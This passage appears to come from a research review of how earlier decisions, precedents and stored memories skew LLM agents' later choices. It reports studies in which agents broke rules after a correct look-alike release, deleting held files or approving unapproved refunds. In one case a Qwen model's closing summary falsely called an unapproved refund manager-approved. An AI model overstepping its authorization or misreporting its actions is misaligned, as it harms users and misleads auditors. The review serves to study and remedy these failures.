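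Judgements of unrelated items also affect each other. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models (4 to 9 billion weights) judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Putting the same items into different random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers. To find out why, they replaced only the model's earlier verdicts, which changed 7% to 23% of decisions, or only the other items' texts, which changed 9% to 26%. So outcomes and facts each affected decisions here too, although the percentages don't show in which direction. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions. The models' overall ability to rank items stayed nearly the same throughout, so a developer who checks only average accuracy would miss the problem.

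*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals after a conversation in which most answers had been "yes" or most had been "no". The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations tested. The effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about without the history, which fits the findings on borderline requests.

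A history of five answers had about the same effect as a history of fifty. Temkit takes this as evidence against gradual Bayesian updating. But if the first five answers were enough for the model to infer the task, the Bayesian account would also predict little change from adding more.

The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. Temkit concludes that a history pulls answers toward its majority. But the reported scores, under the paper's own formula, mean that a history of mostly "no" made "no" less likely. In a follow-up on two small models, the probability of "yes" rose whether the history was mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The paper is good evidence that earlier answers change later ones, but weak evidence that models copy them.

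Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepSeek, which decided three clear requests and then a borderline one in the same conversation. Approval of the borderline request was 9.4 points lower after three approvable requests than after three deniable ones, but the interval (−26.8 to 5.4) included zero. The conversation contained both the facts of the earlier requests and the model's decisions on them, so the effects of the facts and the decisions may have partly cancelled out.

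### Re-deciding old cases before showing them

Because labels have so much influence, an error in a recorded decision can spread to later decisions. Yao and colleagues tested a check in which a verifier model decides each retrieved case again from its facts. The agent then sees the verifier's decision instead of the stored one.

They built a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies and reversed up to half of the labels. A keyword search fetched three cases for each of the 34 borderline requests. The check had four versions, with either DeepSeek or Haiku as the verifier and one of two procedures. In one procedure, the verifier checked every case in a separate call. In the other, it screened the three cases together and made separate calls only for those it was unsure about or that matched the request unusually well.

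The researchers had planned to measure how far decisions moved toward the wrong labels the agent saw. With a quarter of the stored labels reversed at random, decisions moved by 15.7 points when the agent saw the stored labels and by 7.8 to 10.8 points when it saw a verifier's labels instead. The four reductions ranged from 31% to 50%, short of the 70% the researchers had aimed for, and the interval for each included zero.

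The verifiers never saw the stored labels, so the remaining shift came from their own mistakes, which they would also make in a store with no errors. When every stored label was correct, adding a verifier changed 22% to 30% of decisions, compared with 15% when the researchers reran the same prompt. That excess was statistically clear for only one of the four versions.

An analysis that the researchers added later is more favourable to the verifiers. It measures how far decisions moved from those made with correct labels toward those that the reversed labels favoured. The first column of figures below shows the results when a random quarter of the labels were reversed, and the second when the reversed quarter were the cases that the search ranked highest. The last column gives accuracy, under random errors, on 44 separate cases where the rules determine the answer.

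| What the agent saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases | Accuracy on rule cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 points | 40.2 points | 94.7% |
| Stored labels and an instruction to re-derive them | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| A verifier's labels (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 | 94.7% to 97.0% |
| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

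Dropping the labels protected against random errors about as well as verification did, and it needs no extra calls. It did worse when the errors were in the top-ranked cases. The 16.7 points can't be damage from wrong labels, because the agent saw no labels. The measure treats decisions made with correct labels as the standard, so an agent also scores badly if it only loses the influence of those labels. That standard is debatable for borderline requests, which have no computed answer to check against. On the rule cases, dropping the labels caused no loss of accuracy that this small test could detect.

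Verification may also look better here than it would in practice. Most of the stored cases were ones DeepSeek had already decided the same way twice, so they were easy for it to re-decide. A real store also contains old borderline cases, which would be as hard for a verifier as the new request. The verifier also couldn't use anything the original decision-maker knew but didn't write down.

Neither remedy removes the facts contrast, and a proposal to pass on only reasoning would also have to address it. Correcting the labels would not make precedents safe either, because an agent can still break a rule after a series of correct decisions.

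### The case for precedents

Dropping recorded outcomes also loses information, because written rules rarely describe everything a community expects and past decisions can supply some of what is missing. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines in five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. The other two were groups of people with different experiences of online abuse, and the task was to predict how toxic they would rate a post.

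With past cases, a language model matched the group's actual decisions more often in four of the five groups, by 20.8 to 32.9 points. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, the gain was 10.6 points and not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents help less there because moderation is more lenient. People who used past cases also did better than people who used guidelines in the same four groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 points.

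These gains are large, but the model (the older gpt-4-turbo-preview) did a different task from the one in the refund experiments. It judged, one at a time, whether each of 15 retrieved cases was relevant to the new one. A program then adopted the most common outcome among the relevant cases. The cases didn't all fit in the model's context window, so it couldn't read them together and choose the outcome itself.

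After selecting the relevant cases, the human participants also gave their own decision, which could differ from the majority of those cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, they were significantly more accurate, by 20 points. For people, then, the benefit in the four groups came from making the past outcomes binding. The refund agent worked more like the participants making free decisions, since it saw past cases but didn't have to follow them.

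The two studies also have different standards of correctness. Chen and Zhang assume that the recorded outcomes are right and count a decision as correct if it matches what the community decided, so the task is mostly to follow precedent. In the refund experiments, the written policy is supposed to determine the answer, so it is a problem if a label changes the answer when the request stays the same. A developer therefore needs to know whether past decisions help define the right answer or only illustrate a rule that already defines it.

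Later work also supports basing new decisions on a count of past outcomes. *Case as Judge* (2026) tested a moderation system that retrieves precedents, counts their outcomes and compares the count with a threshold. On comments from one subreddit, 87.9% of the comments it flagged were violations, and it caught 90.3% of all violations. The corresponding figures for few-shot prompting were 68.3% and 69.8%.

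Adding past cases to written rules has mixed results. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which read text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. They added the five most similar past cases to the rules and kept the possible answers the same. Jev generally became better at identifying which rule a post had broken. The past cases often changed how frequently Laya reported a violation without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

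## How an agent's own earlier actions become examples

An agent can build up precedents without a memory store. When it works through a batch of similar cases, each decision stays in its context and can act as an example for the next. The researchers chose the past cases and their outcomes in the refund experiments, but an action history contains the agent's own decisions, all of which may be correct.

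### One correct release, then a forbidden one

Tian and colleagues tested whether a correct decision can lead an agent to break a rule later in the same session. In their setting, a large model in the cloud plans the work and a small model on the user's device handles the private data. The cloud model sends ten requests in a row to the small model, which can carry out each one, skip it or ask the user.

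The requests are to delete old files, approve refunds or remove unused software packages. Some items are off limits. A file may be under a legal hold, a refund above $200 needs a manager's approval, and a package has to stay if the code still imports it. The task prompt doesn't state these rules, so the agent has to recognise a restricted item from its description.

The seventh item is always restricted. The two versions of the queue described earlier differ only at the third item, which is ordinary in the control version and a look-alike in the precedent version. A look-alike carries the same kind of restriction as the seventh item, except that someone with authority has lifted it. For example, the legal department has released the hold on a file, or a named manager has approved a refund. Acting on the third item is correct in both versions, and acting on the seventh is a violation in both.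 (Two other language models checked this, not people.)

If $V$ stands for a violation at the seventh item, the precedent effect is

$$\Delta = P(V \mid \text{look-alike at position 3}) - P(V \mid \text{ordinary item at position 3}).$$

The third item calls for the same action in both versions, so a general habit of saying yes should affect them about equally. The researchers counted every run, including runs where the agent declined to act on the look-alike. Qwen3.5-4B acted on it in only 66% of runs, so $\Delta$ probably understates how much an actual release affects that model.

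The study tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from nine developers. The table shows the share of runs without a violation for seven of these models.

| Model | After an ordinary item | After a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% |
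| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

A clean record without the precedent did little to prevent violations. Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule in 1 of 192 control runs and in 45 of 192 runs that followed a look-alike.

The share fell in all 13 models, but the evidence is weak for the least affected models. The paper reports each model's result at the sampling setting that gave the largest effect. At the one setting all the models shared, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B never broke the rule in either version. Seed-OSS-36B's drop of 0.3 points comes from four violations in 1,536 runs (p = 0.12, or 0.03 on a new set of items). In seven models that were more strongly affected, the effect appeared again every time the researchers repeated the runs.

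The effect also depends on the task. The researchers tested seven of the affected models on three new kinds of request. A look-alike clearly increased violations in four models on timesheets, in two or three on maintenance orders, and in none on contracts awaiting signature.

Each of the 13 models fit on a single GPU, and the seven largest ran as compressed versions. The researchers tested no frontier models, so the study doesn't show that the effect occurs in the strongest commercial agents. Among the 13, newer models did no better than older ones, and the most affected, Nemotron-3.5, was one of the most recent.

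The models acted without reasoning first in the main test, but Tian and colleagues let four of them reason in a more realistic one, set at a telephone company's customer service desk with its own tools and policy. They added a rule against lifting a line's suspension after its contract had ended. All four models broke this rule more often right after correctly lifting another suspension than after turning on roaming for another line. Violations rose from 18 to 237 of 384 runs for Nemotron-3.5, but only from 2 to 19 of 768 for Qwen3.5-9B. The increase for Qwen3.5-9B was about 2 percentage points, compared with 23 in the queues. The reasoning, the explicit rule and the change of task could each account for the difference.

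Small effects add up if the cloud model resends a refused request. An agent that wrongly acts on an item with probability $p$ does so at least once in $N$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.05$, this passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. The formula overstates the risk when $p$ is an average over items, because an agent may almost never act on some of them. To measure the risk directly, the researchers sent the same request ten times in fresh sessions. Nemotron-3.5 acted at least once on 75% of restricted items when the queue contained a look-alike, and on 18% when it didn't. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 45% and 7%.

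### What the agent carries over

Either the notice that a restriction had been lifted or the agent's own response to it might have affected the agent. To separate the two effects, Tian and colleagues took runs in which the agent had acted on the look-alike and replaced only that action with a skip or a question to the user. They left the notice in the context and ran the agent again from the seventh item.

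In all seven models of the main swap test, an agent was more likely to skip the restricted item if its history showed a skip, and more likely to ask if its history showed a question. The same swap at an ordinary item changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much. So the agents were mostly repeating what they had done with a similar item, and the notice alone can't explain the violations.

The swap doesn't show how the earlier action affected the later one. The agent might copy the earlier action, as an induction head copies text. Or it might infer a rule from that action, such as "we delete files with hold tags", in which case skipping the look-alike would be evidence for the opposite rule.

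The effect was stronger when the two items were more alike, as with near-copies in the refund experiments. In one test, Qwen3.5-4B never approved a restricted $2,400 refund without a precedent. It approved the refund in 13.5% of runs after correctly approving one for $210, and in 56% after correctly approving one for $2,150. The number of precedents mattered much less, with four look-alikes having about the same effect as one. A single look-alike still raised violations eight items later.

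Adding a status field beside each item that showed whether the agent was allowed to act on it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Restating the rule removed less wherever the researchers compared the two. This suggests that the agents' errors came mostly from failing to apply the rule to the item, a step the status field does for them. Tian and colleagues treat the status field as a diagnostic test rather than a remedy, because a program that already knew each item's true status could block the action directly.

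Other evidence also suggests that the agents misjudged the item rather than knowingly broke the rule. When asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most models wrote "ALLOWED" before the violations that followed a look-alike. A simple classifier could distinguish the restricted item from an ordinary one using the internal activations of two Qwen models. But it also classed the released look-alike as restricted, because it had detected the hold tag or the large amount rather than whether the restriction still applied.

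In one refund session, Qwen3.5-9B approved a $2,150 refund that had a manager's approval and later a $2,400 refund that had none. Its closing summary listed both as approved by a manager, so the agent also failed to keep track of what the manager had authorized. In a run where the third item was an ordinary refund, the same model wrote that the $2,400 request exceeded the limit and lacked approval, and asked the user what to do.

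### Auditing and retraining

An auditor can find the wrongful refund by checking it against its own record. Finding the cause is harder because every earlier decision was right, so an auditor who looks for the first faulty step will stop at the refund itself. The auditor could even read the closing summary and conclude that nothing went wrong.

To find the cause, the auditor would have to rerun the session with an earlier item changed or removed. Tian and colleagues did this with sessions that ended in a violation. In two Qwen models, deleting the look-alike's turn cut the probability of the violation by more than 90%, after subtracting the effect of deleting an ordinary item. In GLM-4.7-Flash, it cut the probability by only 23% to 31%, so most of that model's violations had other causes. A developer who tests an agent on one request at a time would miss the precedent effect.

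Some remedies leave the model unchanged. A program can have the same model judge each release again in a fresh context, without the earlier decisions. This removed most of the effect on average, but it required an extra call for every release, made the agents ask users more often, and did not help one model, granite-4.2-8B. An instruction to check each item's status worked in one experiment and failed in another.

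As a remedy, Tian and colleagues favour training the agent on another model's decisions. Their teacher was Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models. It worked through queues that each contained a released look-alike and a still-restricted item, in either order. Each queue also had a mirror version in which both items had been released, so an agent trained on both versions can't succeed by refusing everything with a hold tag. The training used the teacher's replies at only four points in each conversation and changed a small add-on to the model, leaving the original weights unchanged.

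All eleven retrained models avoided violations in nearly every run on new items, and they acted on look-alikes at least as often as before. When the researchers left look-alikes out of the training data, granite-4.2-8B avoided violations in only 42% of runs, compared with 82% before any training. The benefits of retraining also carried over to timesheets and maintenance orders in most of the models, but in Nemotron-Cascade-2 the retraining removed only about 9% of the effect there. A developer who uses a commercial model through an interface may be unable to train it this way.

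In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) found that 14 of 17 frontier models chose a harmful action in most scenarios when told to stay consistent with a harmful history. Several never chose a harmful action without that instruction.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

An action can serve as an example even when the context shows it failed. In the experiment described earlier, six small models became more likely to write a tool call after seeing it fail, and the call's text accounted for most of the increase. Gumaan found that adding a hint to the error message barely changed the effect. Quoting the failed call in that message made repetition more likely, as did a second failure of the same call. Because the correct call shared most of its text with the failed one, it also became more likely, but by much less.

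Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks for up to six steps each. The table compares five ways of handling a failure. The repeat rate is the share of failed calls that exactly matched an earlier failed call in the same run.

| After a failed call | Repeat rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
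| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Keep both and block the exact text of the call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition. The model always wrote the most probable next token, so when it returned to the same context, it wrote the same call again. A model that samples with some randomness would repeat itself less.

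Blocking the text prevented most exact repeats but didn't necessarily lead to a better call. In one run, the model kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. None of the three changes that removed or blocked the failed call improved task success. Instructing the model not to repeat calls raised task success by 17 points, though it had no clear effect on repetition. These success figures come from one very small model and 24 tasks, so they aren't a good guide to what a stronger agent would do.

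In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) draws on building the commercial agent Manus and instead recommends leaving failed actions and their error messages in the context, so that the model is less likely to repeat the mistake. Ji reports no measurements. Gumaan's results support Ji's warning against erasing failures, since the model that lost all trace of its failures repeated them most. But they contradict Ji's reason for keeping the full record, at least for small models, where the record made the failed call more likely.

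Both could be right about the models they used. Manus runs on frontier models, while Gumaan's models were all very small. In each model family that Gumaan tested in more than one size, the larger models copied less. Extending this trend suggests the effect would vanish at about 38 billion weights. Gumaan warns against relying on that estimate, which shifts to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion when a single model is left out. Nobody seems to have run the test on a frontier model.

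Replacing a failed call with a short description of the failure is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the evidence and removes text that a model might copy. It does conflict with Ji's advice never to edit earlier turns. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, and for one Claude model Ji gives prices of $0.30 per million tokens for such text and $3 for other text. But if the program replaces the failed call immediately, only the end of the context changes, so most of the discount should remain.

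### Falling into a rhythm

Ji also reports that agents doing repetitive work start to copy their earlier actions. When Manus helped review a batch of 20 CVs, it often repeated similar actions simply because its context was full of them. The developers responded by slightly varying the templates, wording and order in the context. Ji doesn't compare results with and without the variation.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models attend strongly to matching parts of their own previous replies, and that this attention is associated with imitating those replies. In the same situation, an agent with a longer context imitated itself more than one with a shorter context. The researchers paired replies from longer and shorter contexts, trained models to prefer the less repetitive one, and report better performance across eight test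 environments and a research task. Shortening the context can reduce imitation, but it also removes what the agent has learned about its surroundings.

It is unclear whether Ji's variation would prevent the errors in the deletion and refund queues. Different wording would make two files look less alike, but both would still carry a legal-hold tag, even though the legal department had released only one. Tian and colleagues didn't separate the effect of similar wording from that of falling under the same rule. When the cases in a batch are independent, a developer could avoid the problem by starting a fresh session for each one. This is harder for a reviewer who must rank the 20 CVs against each other.

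### Following stored experience

A fresh session removes the action history, but a memory store can bring the same decisions back. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save each task with the actions they took and retrieve the most similar records for later tasks. They describe a tendency, called experience-following, for an agent's output to resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one.

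The store holds pairs $(q_i, e_i)$, where $q_i$ is a past task and $e_i$ is what the agent did. For a new task $q$, the agent retrieves the pairs whose $q_i$ are most similar to $q$ and then produces $e$. An agent follows its experience if the similarity between $e$ and $e_i$ rises with the similarity between $q$ and $q_i$.

The researchers used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver predicts a path for a car, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networked devices. For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a program that detects plagiarised code. Input and output similarity rose together in all three agents, including when AgentDriver ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

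This correlation is weak evidence that the records influenced the agents. Similar questions often have similar answers, whether or not the agent has seen an example. The researchers also plotted running averages over each sequence of tasks, and two averages can rise together because the store is growing. A better test would be to change the record while keeping the task the same.

### How errors spread through a store

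Xiong and colleagues ran such a test on AgentDriver, which retrieves one past case at a time. In the normal version, the retrieved case contained the path the agent had predicted. In the error-free version, they replaced that path in the same case with the correct one. They compared the two versions on 2,000 driving tasks under different policies for what to save.

From the start, the agent did worse with its own paths than in the error-free version. When it saved every case, or when a language model decided which cases to save, the gap widened as the run continued, as one would expect if a poor path leads to another, which the agent then saves and retrieves. When the agent saved only paths close to the correct one, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks it did slightly better than in the error-free version.

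In another test, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's initial records and stopped it from saving new records. Its success rate fell quickly within 500 tasks. Bad records can therefore hurt performance even without a feedback loop, and a feedback loop can make the harm worse.

The next table shows results for all three agents under four saving policies. All the policies began with the same 100 or 180 records. The fixed store never changed. The strict check saved only results that matched the correct answer, as a stand-in for human review.

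| What the agent saved | EHRAgent accuracy | AgentDriver success | CIC-IoT Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed store) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that passed an automatic check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every case gave the worst result for each agent, though the CIC-IoT Agent hardly changed. That way, EHRAgent ended with about 2,400 records and did worse than it had with 100. The strict check did best throughout, but it needs the correct answer, which a deployed agent rarely has. The automatic check is more realistic. Compared with the fixed store, it nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but made AgentDriver perform worse.

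There seems to be no direct replication of these tests on models from 2026. The closest study is Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, which used Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Agents that retrieved their own past trajectories beat agents without memory for every model and set of tasks, by 5 to 23 points. (The study's main subject is errors that return through rules an agent draws from its trajectories.)

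This is consistent with the poor results of saving every case, because a store with many errors can be better than no memory but worse than a few reliable records. Wang and colleagues compared stored trajectories with no memory, whereas Xiong and colleagues compared them with a small store of good examples. The newer system also saved each trajectory's outcome, which may have helped the agents tell successes from failures.

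Errors don't always accumulate. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced false statements inserted into the memory of two conversational models with 7 billion weights each. The errors were still in memory in the next round and usually appeared in answers to direct questions. Their influence faded over later rounds. But an error could disappear from a model's ordinary answers and remain in its memory, so a developer who read only those answers might think the error was gone.

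### Deleting old records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting records. One removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. This cut the stores by 60% to 85% and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, so most of the stored records added little to performance.

Under the other rule, the program deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it several times and the tasks in which it did so went badly on average. This improved performance by 0.9 to 4.3 points when the strict check was used to score the results. With the automatic check, it lowered AgentDriver's success by 3 points and the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by nearly 8. An inaccurate check can cause the program to delete good records as well as save bad ones.

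The deleted records often looked relevant because their tasks resembled the new ones, but the agent's output differed from what they contained. The researchers call this misaligned experience replay and list outdated records as one cause. But their rule would be slow to delete an outdated record that had once worked well. EHRAgent's strict version deletes a record once its average success rate is 70% or lower. If a record had helped with 20 tasks in a row and then stopped being correct, it would have to fail nine times before the average fell that far.

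## Outdated prices and other external state

A rule that deletes records after repeated failures removes an outdated price only after the agent has acted on it several times. To catch the error earlier, the agent needs some other sign that the price has changed, because the record looks the same either way. That sign might be a newer record or the age of the existing one. If the agent has neither, it can check the source again.

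### What makes a record stale

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a definition that a program can check. Suppose an agent read $o_i$ from a source $R$ at step $i$, and $o_i$ is still in its context at a later step $j$. Then

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R),$$

so the observation is stale if a new read of the same source would return something different. In their example, a coding agent reads a shop's settings file, which gives free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

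This definition suits questions about the present, but not questions about the past. If the user asks what the threshold was before the change, the right answer is 100, even though a new read would return 50. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, account for this in their scoring. A third of their 300 test questions ask about the past, and the old value counts as correct for those. Treating that value as current counts as an error.

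The definition of staleness therefore also has to include the time a question is about. A record with value $v$ is stale for a question about time $t$ if $v$ differs from the true value at $t$. The record of the laptop's March price, for example, is not stale for an auditor who asks about March. If a price rises and later returns to its old level, a record of the old price also stops being stale for questions about the current price.

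Deleting or rewriting a stale record can therefore remove the correct answer to a question about the past. In Wang and colleagues' test, a method that let a model rewrite old memories in place answered every question about the present correctly, but only 42% of those about the past. Every other method answered at least 95% of the questions about the past correctly.

A stale value can also be harmless. On an order of 120, the old and new shipping thresholds lead to the same answer.

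It is often hard to tell whether stale data caused an agent's mistakes. Amazon's Buy For Me tool, which Amazon says has "agentic AI capabilities", lets customers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon. In late December 2025, the owner of a stationery brand noticed orders from the tool, many of them for products she no longer sold or had run out of, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products*.

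An old copy of her catalogue would explain those orders, but the article doesn't give the technical cause. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* adds that Amazon showed a photo of trousers for one of her stickers, although she had never sold trousers. Old data would not explain that error, so the tool may have had other problems. Amazon told Modern Retail that it was testing the programme, had received positive feedback and let businesses opt out by email.

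### How newer information undoes an older record

Suppose an agent has a record that supplier T delivers in two days. A later message that T now takes nine days is an explicit replacement. If the agent instead learns that T's last three parcels each took nine days, this conflicts with the record only by implication. If it learns that T has closed its local warehouse, the result is knock-on invalidation, because a change in a different fact invalidates the delivery time and any plan based on it.

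*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats knock-on invalidation as a form of implicit conflict, since nobody mentions that the old belief is now wrong. Separating it from other implicit conflicts is useful here because a program needs different information to detect it. A program can find an implied delivery time by comparing records about delivery, but to connect the warehouse with the delivery time, it has to know that one depends on the other.

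### Explicit replacements

Ordinary memory searches handle outdated facts badly even when a newer record explicitly replaces the old one, which should be the easy case. They rank records by similarity to the question, and a question about which team a cyclist rides for now matches the record of his old team about as well as the record of his new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) collected 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's employers and companies' owners. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, the top search result was outdated 53% of the time.

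Sorting the best matches by date put a current record first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. But the models still had to answer from a context that included the old records. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7%, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. When Murshed reversed the order of the same records, Qwen gained 14 points instead of losing 23.

Murshed then compared two memory systems that returned the same record first for every question. One had kept older versions of that record, which filled the rest of the results, and the other had overwritten them. Qwen answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the older versions present and 98.3% without them. GLM answered 68.4% and 97.9% correctly.

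Showing the year beside each record nearly eliminated this gap, and both models answered more than 95% of questions correctly even with the old versions in the context. Adding dates is therefore a simple remedy when the context contains both the old and current values and the dates are reliable.

Marking which record is newer worked less well in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the latest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 errors repeated the outdated value.

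In that test, the old values were often true in the real world and the new ones were invented. For example, the models had to treat Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* after reading that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote it. Training would favour the outdated answer, so the test is probably harder than an ordinary price change, since few models have learned what a particular supplier charges for laptops.

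Retrieving more records also lowered accuracy. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved text always included the latest statement.

### Holding the latest value without using it

Agents make the same mistake when they act. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on customer support, IT operations and personal assistance over several sessions. In the hardest tasks, a user set a value, such as an agreed partial refund, in one session and revised it in a later one. The agent then had to act on the latest value.

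With a memory search, the latest value reached the agent's context in 55 of these episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. A program counted a value as used if it appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person checked 100 episodes and found seven in which the agent had used a value but the program missed it, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 30 in 55. In the logs, agents that saw both values sometimes appeared to average them, ask the user, or pick the old one.

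An agent may also have a good reason not to act. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the latest refund amount and then asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the amount seemed to rest only on the user's claim. A benchmark that counts completed refunds would score this as a failure.

Mishra and Mishra also deliberately added outdated records to the memory in the customer support tasks, at a rate of 30%. Success fell by 25 percentage points with a hybrid memory, which combined a search over past sessions with a store of extracted facts. It fell by 20 points with the fact store alone, but this drop was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

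Memories that overwrite old values did better on revised facts. The table gives the range of success rates on the hardest tasks, across three agent models and all three kinds of work.

| Memory | Success on revised facts |
|---|---|
| Search over past sessions | 30% to 95% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 80% to 100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70% to 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern in one set of customer support tasks, with 75% for search and 100% for each of the other two. Putting every past session into the context also worked, because the agent could see which value came last. But on easier customer support tasks, including every session cost 2.7 times as much per episode as having no memory.

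### Overwriting and keeping versions

A program must recognise that two records describe the same thing before it can overwrite a fact. Murshed tested this by shortening names in later records, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". A program that matched names exactly had put the current value first for 97.2% of questions, but this fell to 16.9% with the shortened names. Approximate name matching raised the figure to 71.4%, and to 83.1% when the program also used it on the question.

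Overwriting can also remove the wrong fact. In one method that Murshed rebuilt, a model reviews the five stored facts nearest to each new one and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. When Qwen2.5-14B made these decisions, it deleted facts about people the new record didn't mention, and the method retrieved no version of the answer for 13.3% of the questions. With GLM-4.6, the same method led to correct answers for 98% of questions.

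Versioned facts avoid destroying anything. The store keeps each value with the period when it applied and marks which one is current, so it can answer questions about March as well as September. The agent benefits only if the search takes the marks into account. Graphiti, a memory system that works this way, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. A model answering from that search was right 59.3% of the time. When Murshed put the valid facts first, it was right 89.3% of the time. (These system tests used only 150 facts and one answering model.)

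### Implicit conflicts

Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without openly contradicting it. In one example, a user lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In another, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. A language model drafted the scenarios, experts edited them, and the researchers placed each pair of remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

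Each scenario has three test questions, for a total of 1,200. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old belief is true by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan. The last asks for something that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week. The table averages the results for implied changes to the same fact and for knock-on changes.

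| System | Asked directly | Old belief assumed | Change must be applied | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

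Gemini usually noticed that a fact had changed when asked about it directly, but when a user assumed the old fact was still true, it corrected them only 22% of the time. An agent is more likely to get requests that assume an old fact than direct questions about whether it has changed. Gemini scored 92% on direct questions when a later remark stated the change, but 69% when it had to infer the change from a remark about a different fact.

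Developers have released stronger models since this test, so current agents may score higher. Some of the intended conclusions are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved, but they might only be travelling, so a program that overwrote their address would risk losing the correct one.

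LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini here. LightMem's search returned the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the model still failed 56.1% of those. The trouble began when LightMem stored the new remark, because it rarely used the remark to revise the old record. The remark's three closest matches included the old record in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged only 3.3% of those old records to need an update.

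Chao and colleagues' CUPMEM settles the conflict when new information arrives. A model compares the information with old records on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect. It then keeps each old record, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown. When a question comes, the agent answers from the active records and treats the stale ones as history. If the current value is unknown, the agent can't use the old one instead.

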